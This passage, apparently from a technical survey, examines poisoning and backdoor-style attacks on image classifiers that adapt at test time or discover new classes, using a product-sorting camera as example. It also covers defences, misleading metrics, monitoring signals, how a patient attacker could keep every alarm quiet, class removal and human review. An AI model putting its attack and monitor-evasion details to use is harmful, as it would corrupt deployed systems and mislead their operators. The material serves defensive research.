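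Ordinary images that arrived after the attack could repair much of the damage. DUA's accuracy on blurred images was 66.2% when it received 500 planted images and then 500 ordinary ones, but 44.4% when the order was reversed. It recovered because its running averages give each new image a weight of at least 0.5%, so after 500 ordinary images no more than 8% of the earlier average remains. Ordinary images that arrived before the attack gave much less protection. TTT gained 8.5 points from 5,000 ordinary images and then lost 22.6 points after 100 planted ones.

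### Which assumption matters most

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such results exaggerate the danger. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know a model's current weights, see other users' inputs, or deliver all the planted images before adaptation begins. The attacker they assume knows the starting weights, sends inputs during adaptation and sees only the model's responses to those inputs. They modified the earlier attacks to fit these rules and compared them with their own.

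The table shows the error on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C, with the planted batches spread evenly through the stream. A frozen model had an error of 43.8%. EATA and SAR skip images that the model is uncertain about. CoTTA uses a slowly changing teacher model, and ROID blends in the model's original weights.

| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, modified | Cong and colleagues' attack, modified | Most damaging attack tested |
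|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Under these rules, the older attacks did little damage except to TENT. But the new attacks made TENT much worse than a model that never adapted, so the conclusion that adaptation is more robust than people believed holds only for some methods.

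The two studies' results probably differ mostly because Wu and colleagues' attacker could see the other images in the batch. Knowing the current weights seems to matter less. When Su and colleagues gave their attacker those weights, TENT's error rose only from 54.1% to 56.8% under one of their attacks and fell slightly under the other. An attacker who can see the batch can design planted images that shift the batch's statistics just enough to change one particular image's label. Otherwise, the planted images have to work on images the attacker has never seen. This explanation is an inference, because Su and colleagues didn't remove the assumptions from Wu and colleagues' attack one at a time, and the two studies used different networks and levels of damage.

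Someone who places objects in front of the sorting camera can't see the other images either, so the new rules describe that attacker better. The rules still favour the attacker by providing the model's class probabilities for their own inputs, which the attacker uses to keep a private copy of the model up to date. When the attacker had only the starting weights, EATA's worst error fell from 45.2% to 23.8%. This is another reason to return labels without scores, although TENT's error still reached 63.0% without the updated copy.

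Su and colleagues also added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. Their two attacks had raised its error to 54.1% and 73.9%. Skipping uncertain images reduced these figures to 46.2% and 35.9%. The second fell further because only that attack relied on uncertain images. Training the model to give the same answer for altered copies of an image reduced the errors to 24.0% and 20.1%, and adding a slow-moving average of the weights brought both to about 20%, close to the error without an attack.

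### What later work changes

A model with low average error can still have a backdoor. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attacker who wants the model to misclassify only images that carry a trigger, such as a patch on an object. The attacker knows the starting weights but not the adaptation method, and can't see other users' images. Unlike ordinary backdoor attacks, which poison the training data, this one uses only inputs sent after release.

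On CIFAR-10-C, between 79% and 96% of images with the trigger received the attacker's label, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. On ImageNet-C, the range was 88% to 97%. Earlier attacks in their original form never exceeded 9%, because they weren't designed for triggers. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so monitoring for a sudden rise in one class would detect little.

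The defences also did worse against this attack. The model was more certain about the planted images than about ordinary ones, so skipping uncertain images didn't help. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time when a median replaced the batch mean. Averaging the weights cut the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the planted images raised it to about 41%. CoTTA, which Su and colleagues found robust, averages weights this way. A builder who tested only overall accuracy could therefore conclude that averaging had solved the problem.

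For the attack to work, the planted images must be in the same batch as the images with the trigger. The attacker can also change the planted images' pixels directly, by up to 16 steps out of 255, whereas someone attacking the sorting camera would have to achieve the same effect with physical objects. A patch is easy to attach, but objects that steer an update precisely would be much harder to make.

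*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies the same threat in federated systems, where many devices each adapt their own copy of a shared model to local inputs.

### Harm without altered images

An attacker can damage a model that learns from its own predictions by submitting unaltered images. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) chose one class, found images of it that the model misclassified, and submitted them again. The model trained on its wrong labels, and many of the self-training methods also trained on randomly altered copies of the same images. This moved the boundary of the neighbouring class further into the chosen one, so the model misclassified more images, which the attacker could submit in the next round.

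Hoang and colleagues repeated this attack for 500 rounds of 64 images. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised ROID's error from 28.4% to 37.2% and CoTTA's from 31.1% to 34.2%. The frozen model's error was 72.9%, so all seven adapting methods did better than it even under attack. On CIFAR-100-C, the frozen model's error was only 39.4%, and all seven methods did worse than it under attack. Adaptation can therefore be worth the risk when conditions change a great deal, but it can be a bad choice when a frozen model performs fairly well.

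The attack requires labelled images and control of the stream for a long time. But Hoang and colleagues point out that ordinary users could also resubmit misclassified images without meaning harm. If a bottle got stuck in front of the sorting camera and the model labelled it as a can, the camera would automatically keep submitting images of the misclassified bottle.

Adaptation can fail even on a standard benchmark with no attack. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C without an attack, TENT had an error of 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for a frozen model and 32.1% for CoTTA. One of the attacks lowered TENT's error to 33.9%. Tests of this kind expose a model to one type of damage after another, and a method that updates too freely is prone to catastrophic forgetting. The loop could also cause forgetting if the system trained its encoder on discovered classes without also training on known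 ones.

A stream dominated by one class creates a different problem for batch statistics. Suppose a feature is 5 for cartons and 0 for everything else. In a batch that is 10% cartons, the mean is 0.5, so each carton is 4.5 above it. If a lorry delivers only cartons, the mean is 5, and subtracting it removes the feature that identifies them. Training on the resulting labels could then make a temporary error permanent. A builder can reduce this risk by mixing images from several sites in each batch, but then the statistics no longer adapt to the lighting at any one site.

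Minimising entropy on images from unseen classes is particularly dangerous for the loop. If the model gives a vase a 60% chance of being a bottle, a confidence-based novelty detector may flag it. But each update that lowers entropy on such images makes the model more confident that vases are bottles, until the detector accepts them as bottles and the new class never reaches the buffer. This is an inference, but it follows directly from the entropy minimisation objective.

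Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, propose adding prototypes for unseen inputs while the model trains itself, so that a vase can match something other than a known class. Of the adaptation methods here, this is the closest to the loop in which a model adds its own classes. A builder would need to protect the added prototypes as carefully as any discovered class, because if an attacker planted one, the system could use it both to label later images and to train the encoder.

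A simpler precaution is to keep flagged images out of weight updates until their cluster has passed the class-creation rule and any trial period. The detector would still miss 30 images of the unseen class every day, and the camera would train on them with wrong labels. These images are a tiny share of the stream, but they could be a large share of those assigned to a rare known class.

### Frozen encoders, adapters, replay and resets

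Builders can limit how much unlabelled data changes a network in several ways, which they can also combine.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | The features of every class, and so the prototypes and anchors | The network can't adjust to new conditions |
| Small adapters | The original weights, which come back into use when the builder removes the adapter | Images that pass through the adapter remain exposed |
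| Replay of trusted data | Accuracy on known classes | Storage and training time; discovered classes have no trusted labels |
| Periodic resets | Against damage that would otherwise last indefinitely | The system also loses useful adjustments |

Freezing the encoder gives the strongest protection, provided that the builder also freezes the batch statistics. A network whose weights never change can still give different labels to the same image if it recalculates those statistics for each batch. Freezing doesn't stop a planted cluster from becoming a class, but it keeps the damage outside the encoder. How much accuracy is lost by freezing depends on how much conditions vary. In Su and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C tests, freezing the network reduced accuracy far more than any attack on CoTTA did. For the sorting camera, a builder can control the lamps and collect labelled images from each site, so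 freezing the encoder and retraining it occasionally under supervision is a sensible default. Adaptation is easier to justify for an outdoor camera that has to work in fog and snow.

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that engineers add to a frozen network. None of these studies tested an adapter on its own, but methods that change only the normalisation layers are a close comparison. Results for those methods suggest that having few trainable weights gives little protection by itself. DUA changed under 1% of its network's parameters, yet ten images lowered its performance by 34 points. The methods that Nguyen and Nguyen attacked also changed only the normalisation layers.

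The adapter's position probably matters more than its size. If the original network handles every image first and only rejected images pass through the adapter, planted images can't change how the system treats images the original network accepts. A separate adapter for each site would confine the effects of an attack or a broken lamp to that site, but each adapter would have fewer ordinary images to dilute planted ones. Both protections are inferences from the design.

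Replay mixes stored, human-labelled images into each update, so that the system minimises

$$L_{\text{unlabelled}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{trusted}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the trusted images. An update that harmed a known class would raise the second term, and training would pull the class back. Hoang and colleagues found that replay made their attack less effective but did not eliminate the risk. They found the same when they slowed the updates or blended in the original weights. A large $\lambda$ gives more protection but holds the model closer to the conditions in the old images. Replay also can't show that a pseudo-label is wrong. A planted class that doesn't interfere with the known ones would leave the trusted term almost unchanged.

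A reset returns the network to its saved starting weights. Hoang and colleagues regard it as the only remedy once a model has collapsed, meaning it has stopped predicting at least one class. The models that Cong and colleagues saw recover hadn't reached that point. But a reset limits only how long the damage lasts, since an attack that needs ten images can start again within minutes. With DUA, restarting the whole procedure would even help the attacker, because the next few images would again get the largest weights in the running averages.

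CoTTA resets weights gradually, giving each one a small chance of returning to its original value at every update. With the 1% chance that Su and colleagues used, about half the weights have been reset at least once after 69 updates. Resetting alone reduced the error under their strongest attack from 73.9% to 50.7%, but it brought no further improvement when they combined it with the other defences.

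Resets cause an extra problem in a system that adds classes. A discovered class's prototype calculated with the adapted encoder no longer matches the features that the restored encoder produces. The builder therefore has to keep the images behind each discovered class and recalculate every affected prototype before the system uses it again.

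## Testing, monitoring and undoing class additions

Each protection described so far covers one step of the loop, so a builder also needs to test before release whether they work together, monitor the loop afterwards, and have a way to remove a bad class. The evidence on scoring comes from fixed image collections, and the evidence on removal comes from models trained on labelled data, so applying either to a running loop is an inference.

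### The usual scores

The system gives a discovered class only a number, so nobody can directly mark it right or wrong. Testers instead run the system on images whose true classes they have withheld from it, then compare its groups with those classes.

Clustering accuracy pairs each of the system's classes with one true class, choosing the pairing that makes the most images correct. If $f(x)$ is the system's class for image $x$, $y(x)$ is the true class and $A$ is a one-to-one pairing, the score for $N$ images is

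$$\max_A\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big[A(f(x))=y(x)\big]$$

B3 can be computed without pairing clusters with true classes. For each image, precision is the share of its cluster that belongs to its true class, and recall is the share of its true class that is in its cluster. If $P$ and $R$ are the average precision and recall over all images, B3 is $2PR/(P+R)$.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much an image's cluster reveals about its true class. One common version is

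$$\frac{2\,I(C;Y)}{H(C)+H(Y)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between clusters $C$ and true classes $Y$, and $H$ is entropy. It is zero when the clusters reveal nothing and one when the two groupings are identical.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues found that B3 and NMI work poorly on small batches with many classes. In their hardest test, a batch held about 50 novel images from 50 classes. A useless system that put every image in its own cluster would get a B3 of about 0.78 on such a batch, because many classes appear only once.

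They therefore designed the open-world metric:

$$\frac{N_{KK}\,\text{Acc}+N_{UU}\,\text{B3}}{N}$$

Here $N_{KK}$ is the number of known images that the system treats as known, and Acc is its accuracy on them. $N_{UU}$ is the number of novel images that it treats as novel, and B3 is calculated only on those. Known images treated as novel, and novel images treated as known, count only in the total, $N$, so they lower the score.

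The metric suits a test in which half the images are novel. But the unseen class makes up only 0.1% of the sorting camera's images, so identifying all of them rather than none would raise the score by at most 0.001. A builder should therefore score discovery separately from accuracy on known classes. Jafarzadeh and colleagues also say the metric isn't sufficient by itself, because it penalised their clusters of tree trunks and treetops for not matching the human labels.

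### How matching can hide a false class

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, point out a more serious flaw in clustering accuracy. A known class has a fixed meaning, but the pairing can be made without regard to it. The counts below come from their example, and the class names come from the sorting camera.

| True class | Labelled "bottle" | Put in the discovered class |
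|---|---|---|
| Bottle (known) | 7 | 44 |
| Vase (unseen) | 46 | 5 |

The discovered class is false, since 44 of its 49 images are bottles. If the "bottle" class is paired with bottles and the discovered class with vases, only 12 of the 102 images are correct. But the score is calculated with whichever pairing gives the most correct images. Here that pairs "bottle" with vases and the discovered class with bottles, so 90 images count as correct.

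Wang and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which an image of a known class counts as correct only if it gets that class's own label, and the scorer pairs new classes only with unseen ones. The next table shows the results of each measure on the same 102 images.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, any pairing | 88% |
| Clustering accuracy, known labels fixed | 12% |
| B3 | 0.79 |
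| NMI | 0.48 |
| Open-world metric | 0.12 |

Unlike the open-world metric, B3 and NMI also fail to detect the problem, because they compare groups regardless of what the labels mean.

The effect is large on some real data. Wang and colleagues scored the same predictions both ways for seven combinations of method and encoder. On Herbarium 19, a collection of plant specimens from 683 classes, the usual score overstated accuracy on unseen classes by between 17.4 and 25.6 points. Switching to the other score lowered one version of SimGCD from 38.3% to 12.6%, moving it from second place to last, and moved a method called ProtoGCD from sixth to first. The two scores agreed exactly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, so the problem mainly affects collections whose classes look alike.

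An improvement can also look smaller on the usual score. Wang and colleagues changed the training of that version of SimGCD, which raised its accuracy on unseen plants by 6.7 points on the usual score and 30.9 on the stricter one. But its accuracy on known plants fell from 77.3% to 57.9% on the stricter score, so a builder needs the figures for both known and unseen classes.

Wang's results on damaged images also rely on the usual pairing. That pairing overstated accuracy on unseen cars by up to 3.1 points in tests with the same kind of encoder and undamaged images. Wang's results are therefore probably somewhat too high, but nobody has measured the overstatement on damaged images.

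### Test streams for the whole loop

The unseen classes in a test must be new to the encoder as well as to the classifier. Jafarzadeh and colleagues criticise earlier open-world tests in which the encoder had already trained on the classes later used as unknowns. A builder using a public encoder can test with photographs of the company's own products, which are less likely to have been in the encoder's training data.

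The table shows the test adapted to the sorting camera. The streams are based on the failures described in earlier sections, and no study has tested the full set.

| Stream | Contents | Main failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary images, once with unseen classes at realistic rates and once with none | With no unseen classes, every discovered class is false |
| Imbalanced | Unseen classes that appear 100, 10 and 1 times a day; a delivery of cartons only | Missed rare classes; a known class split in two |
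| Duplicated | One object photographed 20 to 200 times | A class made from a single object |
| Degraded | Blur, noise or dim light at one site, in 5% to 100% of its images | Classes based on damage; missed new classes |
| Planted | 10, 29, 58 and 290 submissions, at once and spread over weeks | The smallest attack that succeeds |

Testing a defence at one level of damage isn't enough. In tests with noise on CIFAR-100, Wang's defence beat SimGCD by 2.4 points when 5% of the unlabelled images were damaged and by 31.6 points when all of them were. A builder who tested only at 5% might have rejected the defence.

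The number of planted images matters more than their percentage, because the class-creation rule is based on a count. About 29 submissions should be enough to create a new class. Some tests should use planted images to try to create a class, and others to try to merge two classes or move a prototype. Whoever designs the images should know how the defences work.

The test stream should also continue after the last planted image and introduce a new genuine class, because a planted class could absorb images of a real class that appears later. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes a related attack on models that learn labelled classes in rounds. The attacker gives images in one round a label that belongs to a later round, such as marking a handwritten 2 as a 9, so the model has already learned something else under that label when the real 9s arrive. That attack requires writing labels, which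 an outsider can't do in the loop.

The builder should record four results for each run. The first is the number of false classes, which are discovered classes in which no unseen class makes up most of the images. Planted classes need a separate count, because twenty photographs of one real object can look like a valid class. The second is the number of unseen classes the system missed. The third is the loss of accuracy on known classes, compared with a frozen copy of the model running on the same stream. The fourth is time to detection, measured from a class's first image to its activation. A class that the system never finds should stay in the results, for example as "not found in 60 days". If the builder leaves such classes out, the average time improves whenever the system misses one that is slow to detect.

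Counting the detector's errors helps to locate a fault. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses "false novelty" for a known input flagged as new and "missed novelty" for a new input accepted as known. If false classes increase while false novelties don't, the clustering or the class-creation rule is more likely to be the cause than the detector.

### How many runs are enough

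A test with no failures doesn't show that the system never fails. If it fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs, all without failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
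| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If 60 test runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 4.9%. One failure raises it to 7.7%. If each run stands for a month of operation, a 5% failure rate means a 46% chance of at least one failure within a year. Published experiments use far fewer runs. Jafarzadeh and colleagues ran each test five times, and Wang ran each one once.

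The runs must also be independent, so the builder needs to vary the classes, sites and days. Shuffling the same images 60 times doesn't give 60 independent tests if the same three unseen classes appear in all of them. Even with independent runs, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. An attacker doesn't choose at random, so 60 failed attempts with one attack are little evidence that a different attack would fail.

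### Studies of the complete loop

Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to October 2026 found no study that attacks or audits the complete loop, from the novelty detector to a discovered class that affects decisions. One may exist elsewhere. The closest studies each leave out an essential part of the loop.

Song and colleagues use the term "end-to-end robustness", but they attack a detector and a classifier, neither of which adds classes. Jafarzadeh and colleagues run the whole class-adding loop, but without an attacker. Yang and colleagues hide a new class inside a known one, but they do so using false labels before the model is released.

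*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who can change the data for only one task in a sequence and can't see the model. The paper argues that most standard defences don't suit this setting, because they assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned. The same objection applies to a planted class, since its images may all come from the attacker. But the study's models learn from labelled classes, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could get a cluster past a class-creation rule.

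A builder who runs the test above would therefore have no published result to compare it with.

### Signals to watch after release

The rate of class creation is the easiest signal to monitor. Suppose the camera normally adds one class a month on average, at random times. It will add three or more in about 8% of months and five or more in about 0.4%. An alarm set at three would go off by chance about once a year, and an alarm set at five rarely would.

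The next signal is how far each class depends on a few sources. If source $i$ supplied a share $s_i$ of a class's images, the effective number of sources is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

A class with 16 images from one supplier and one from each of four others has five sources, but its effective number of sources is 1.5. The builder needs to compare this figure with the one for ordinary traffic, because a supplier that ships most of the goods will also account for most of the images in many genuine classes. The builder can calculate the same figure for cameras and for days.

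The third signal is accuracy on a fixed, human-labelled set of images that the system never learns from. The builder should compare results image by image, because total accuracy stays the same if one bottle moves into a new class and the system starts getting one can right. If a discovered class captures 0.5% of bottles, a set with 200 bottles has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and a set with 600 has a 95% chance. The set needs images from each site, and it can't measure errors on classes it doesn't contain.

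Checking these signals every day makes false alarms likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated on 60 independent days, has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the false alarm rate over the whole period. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies a sequential test to models that keep adapting, and estimates their errors without labels. The test detected both harmful changes in the data and adaptation that had gone wrong. According to the paper, it may detect problems too late for uses where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. Checking the test's main assumption requires labelled data, although the assumption held in nearly all of the cases tested.

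### What a patient attacker can keep normal

A patient attacker could keep all three signals normal. One planted class fits the usual monthly rate. Four supplier accounts that contribute equally give an effective source count of four. A planted object that resembles no known class can leave every result on the trusted set unchanged. Five submissions a day are far too few to change the buffer's size noticeably. This is an inference from how the signals work, since nobody has tested them against such an attacker.

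The attacker will find it harder to hide the result they want. If they plant a class so that the camera diverts certain goods, those goods can be traced to wherever they end up. The camera can log every decision that would have been different without a discovered class, and an operator can review the most costly ones first. This won't reveal a class that the attacker has planted but not yet used.

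An attacker can also exploit the alarms. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) explains that planted data can set off an alarm when nothing has changed. During a real change, planted data that contradict that change can misdirect or cancel the system's adaptation. If an alarm stops the camera from adding classes, an attacker who keeps setting it off can block every real new class. Stopping is still the safer response because the known classes keep working, but repeated alarms need investigating as a possible attack.

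### Removing a class and its effects

A builder can remove a class cleanly only if they have kept the right records since before the class appeared. No study has tested such records on a loop, so the design here is inferred from the loop's steps.

Each time the system adds, changes or removes a class, it should save a new version of the class list, along with the prototypes, the thresholds and the encoder version. It should label every decision with the version of the class list it used. It should never reuse the number of a deleted class, because old decisions and reports would then appear to refer to the new class.

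For each class, the system also needs to record the images that formed it, their sources and times, the detector's scores, the clustering settings and the results of the class-creation rule. After the class is activated, the record should also list every image that moves its prototype. An operator who finds one planted class can then look for other classes whose images came from the same sources.

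When a class looks suspicious, the operator should first stop it from affecting decisions, which takes one setting and is easy to reverse. The next step is to remove its images from the buffer and the training data. If the builder deletes the class but returns its 20 images to the buffer, the camera could create the same class again within about five hours. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes the same problem in ordinary training, where retraining from scratch fails if some poisoned data remain unidentified, because the new model learns the attacker's trigger again.

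Deleting the class is enough only if nothing else has learned from it. In the earlier example of a class with four images, planted images at 10 and then 12 moved the average from 0 to about 3.7. The builder can subtract a known bad image $z$ from an average $\mu$ of $n$ images:

$$\mu'=\frac{n\mu-z}{n-1}$$

Subtracting the image at 10 leaves an average of 2.4 instead of 0, because the image at 12 is still there. The system accepted the image at 12 only because it had already accepted the one at 10.

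In some versions of the loop built by Jafarzadeh and colleagues, a false class can change the boundaries of later classes even with a frozen encoder, because the loop uses images from existing classes as negative examples when it learns a new one. A false class may also have absorbed images of a real unseen class that would otherwise have reached the buffer, so the operator should send those images through the novelty detector again.

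The thorough remedy is to restore the last version saved before the false class was added and replay the recorded inputs without the planted ones. For the camera, 30 days of inputs are three million images. At an assumed 100 images a second, the replay would take a little over eight hours, during which the camera could run on its known classes alone. An operator of *TALON*, the system of Wu and colleagues, would have to restore the encoder and the prototypes from the same moment and replay every image, including those unrelated to the false class.

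Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data without a full replay. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those data. Current methods don't reliably achieve this. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on poisoned models and assumed that the owner had already found all the poisoned data. Success still varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, could no longer maintain the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the number of mislabelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

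Schoepf and Foster studied the more realistic case, in which the owner has found only part of the poisoned data. Unlearning with their method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. An attacker can also target the removal itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that planted data can slow down some unlearning methods and increase the computation they need. Replay is a useful fallback because the time it takes depends mostly on how many inputs the system has recorded.

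A builder can rehearse removing classes during the planted-input tests. After each successful attack, the operator removes the class and compares the repaired system with a copy that processed the same stream without the planted images. The two should give the same labels to a fresh set of images. If they don't, the records are incomplete or some planted images are still in the system.

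## Placing human review and meeting legal duties

A person who reviews a cluster before the system uses it can stop a false class that would otherwise take hours to remove. But reviewers cost money and make mistakes, so a builder has to decide where in the loop to use them. The experiments below tested how well people or simulated labellers handle clusters and machine advice. None tested a reviewer in a complete loop or under attack, so applying their results to the loop is an inference.

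### Where a reviewer can stand

The most thorough arrangement is for a person to label every image in the buffer. The sorting camera buffers 5,065 images a day, so at 10 seconds each this takes about 14 hours, or nearly two shifts. Only 70 of those images are novel, so the reviewer would see one about every 12 minutes among thousands of ordinary bottles, cans and cartons, and could easily stop paying attention. The stricter 99% threshold reduces the work to about three hours, but the detector then misses more novel images, and these never reach the reviewer.

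A person can instead approve each cluster before activation. If 40 clusters a day pass the class-creation rule and the reviewer looks at five images from each, at about ten seconds per image, the work takes about 33 minutes a day. The system still finds the clusters by itself, and a false class can't affect decisions unless the reviewer wrongly approves it.

If the reviewer checks classes only after activation, the camera acts on a false class until someone notices. If a tenth of a class's decisions are wrong, checking ten a day has a 65% chance of including an error on the first day and a 96% chance within three days. If only 1% are wrong, reaching a 95% chance takes 30 days. Checking ten decisions a day from each of 20 discovered classes takes 33 minutes a day. This work grows with the number of classes the system has ever added, whereas the work of approving clusters depends only on how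 many new ones appear.

The cheapest arrangement is to call a person only when an alarm goes off, but a patient attacker may keep every alarm quiet.

| Review | Time per day | What a false class can do before review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every buffered image | 14 hours | Nothing | Tedious, and most images are false alarms |
| Approve each cluster | 33 minutes | Nothing | Five images may not show the problem |
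| Sample after activation | 33 minutes for 20 classes | Affect decisions for days or weeks | Rare errors take longest to find |
| Review alarms | Minutes, on most days none | Affect decisions indefinitely if no alarm goes off | Depends entirely on the alarms |

### Recording a class without acting on it

A builder can also let the system create a class and record which later images it would assign to that class, but keep the class out of decisions until a person approves it. This resembles the trial period described earlier, except that a trial can end automatically. The reviewer has more evidence because they can see the later images as well as the ones that formed the cluster.

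A new class should stay inactive until a reviewer approves it. If the system activates a class whenever nobody has answered for a week, classes can go into use unreviewed when reviewers are busy. Approval should also apply to one saved version of the class's prototype, because an attacker could otherwise get a harmless class approved and then move its prototype. Until a class is approved, the system shouldn't use it to train the encoder or to set the boundaries of other classes, since either would let the class affect decisions indirectly.

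Applying the automatic conditions before human review saves most of the reviewer's time. If source limits, a minimum time span and a trial reduce the 40 clusters a day to two a week, the reviewer can check all 20 original images and 20 later ones from each cluster in about 13 minutes a week. This hides any real class that the conditions wrongly reject, so it is worth adding a few rejected clusters to each session.

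The system also has to record the reviewer's decisions. Jafarzadeh and colleagues describe a "novelty manager" that can accept a cluster, return it to the buffer, or move it to a set that the system ignores. If a rejected cluster goes back to the buffer, the reviewer may have to reject it again a few hours later. Ignoring everything similar to it is risky because an attacker could submit junk images that resemble an upcoming product, and the reviewer's rejection would then block the real class. A safer rule is to ignore only the rejected images and show the earlier decision beside any similar cluster.

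### How many images to show

If a share $f$ of a large cluster is planted, the reviewer recognises a planted image with probability $q$, and the system shows $n$ images at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-fq)^n$$

If 10% of a cluster's images are planted and the reviewer always recognises a planted image, the reviewer will find at least one in a sample of five images 41% of the time, and in a sample of 20 images 88% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 29 images. If the reviewer recognises only half of the planted images, the figures for five and 20 images fall to 23% and 64%. Reviewing 20 images from each of 40 clusters would take 2.2 hours a day, so a builder might keep the larger sample for classes that can divert goods or stop the line. A cluster that has just reached the minimum size contains only 20 images, and the reviewer can see them all in a little over three minutes.

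If images are chosen for review at random, an attacker can't predict which ones reviewers will see. If the system always showed the images nearest the centre of the cluster, an attacker could place the suspicious ones near the edge. It is probably best to show some images chosen at random and some from the edge, where wrongly merged classes are easier to see.

Showing a reviewer more images, even 20, doesn't help if someone planted the whole cluster, because they will all show the same object and look like an obvious class. The reviewer therefore also needs to see where the images came from, on how many days they arrived, and what adding the class would change. If all 20 came from one supplier in one afternoon, the reviewer should question them even if they match perfectly.

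### The case for no review

Speed is the best argument against waiting for a person. The worm defences described earlier would have been useless if they had waited until morning for approval. Reviewers also can't always reach the system. An underwater vehicle may have no connection for weeks, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues had autonomous robots in mind in their work on learning without labels. Where a mistake does little harm, as when an error-tracking tool opens an unnecessary issue, review may take more of a person's time than the mistakes would.

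A rough calculation helps to decide. Let $p$ be the chance that a cluster is false, $q$ now the chance that the reviewer catches it, $L$ the harm a false class does, $c$ the cost of the review, and $D$ the loss from delaying a genuine class. Review is worth its cost if

$$p\,q\,L>c+(1-p)D$$

At a hypothetical wage of €30 an hour, having a reviewer look at five images costs about €0.42. If a quarter of clusters are false and the reviewer catches half of those, review pays for itself once a false class causes more than about €3 of harm, provided that delay costs nothing. If delaying a genuine class costs €10, that threshold rises to about €63. For most systems, then, the reviewer's wage is a poor reason to skip review, and the cost of delay is the one to measure. This calculation leaves out genuine classes that the reviewer wrongly rejects, which would weaken the case for review.

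An urgent case also doesn't always require a new class. If an unfamiliar gas canister appears on the line, the novelty detector can have it set aside immediately, without anyone deciding its class. This works only where the operator can tolerate setting aside false alarms as well, and the camera has thousands of those a day. Similarly, a disconnected vehicle can record its discovered classes, act only in ways that are easy to reverse, and submit the classes for approval when it returns.

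### How often people accept wrong suggestions

A neat group of pictures labelled "new class" already suggests an answer to the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such suggestions, and most of the detailed evidence about it comes from medicine.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

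| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group answered correctly less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The opening run of correct suggestions may have encouraged trust, but a loop whose first few classes are good is likely to do the same.

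Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, gave 26 British family doctors 20 invented prescribing cases and simulated computer advice that was right 70% of the time. They recorded the doctors' answers before and after the advice, which separates the mistakes it caused from those the doctors would have made anyway. The advice corrected a wrong answer in 13.1% of cases. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in 5.2% of cases, or about one in six of those where the advice was wrong. The doctors still did better with the advice than without it, so automation bias is no reason to hide a system's output altogether.

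Approving a cluster differs from both tasks because the reviewer judges a group of images and often has no answer of their own to start from. Confirming that five pictures show the same thing may be easier than reading a mammogram, but noticing that someone has planted them is probably harder. The medical error rates therefore can't be used as $q$ in the formula above.

A builder can instead measure $q$ by adding two clusters a day that are known to be bad, which takes less than two minutes a day. If the reviewer approves six of the 60 bad clusters added in a month, the true rate of wrong approvals is probably between 4% and 21%. The test clusters should include mixtures of known classes, damaged images and repeated photographs of one object, since a reviewer may be good at spotting one kind and poor at spotting another.

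The form of the question may also matter. The system can hide its own grouping, mix images from the cluster with images from the nearest known class, and ask the reviewer to sort them, instead of asking "Is this a new class?" A reviewer who puts all the crushed bottles with the other bottles has rejected the new class without having to contradict the system. This design follows from the before-and-after experiment but has not been tested directly.

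### Choosing what reviewers see

In active learning, the model chooses which examples a person should label. Most methods choose the images whose labels the model is least sure of, which assumes that the model already has the right list of classes. In *Active Generalized Category Discovery*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adapted active learning to unlabelled data that mix known and new classes.

Their method, Adaptive-Novel, works in rounds. It picks an equal number of the images that the model assigns to each new class. In early rounds it picks the images the model is surest about, because labels for uncertain images can disrupt clusters that are still unstable. It compares the system's class numbers with the human labels at the start and end of each round. Once the match stops changing, it switches to the most uncertain images, which help settle the class boundaries.

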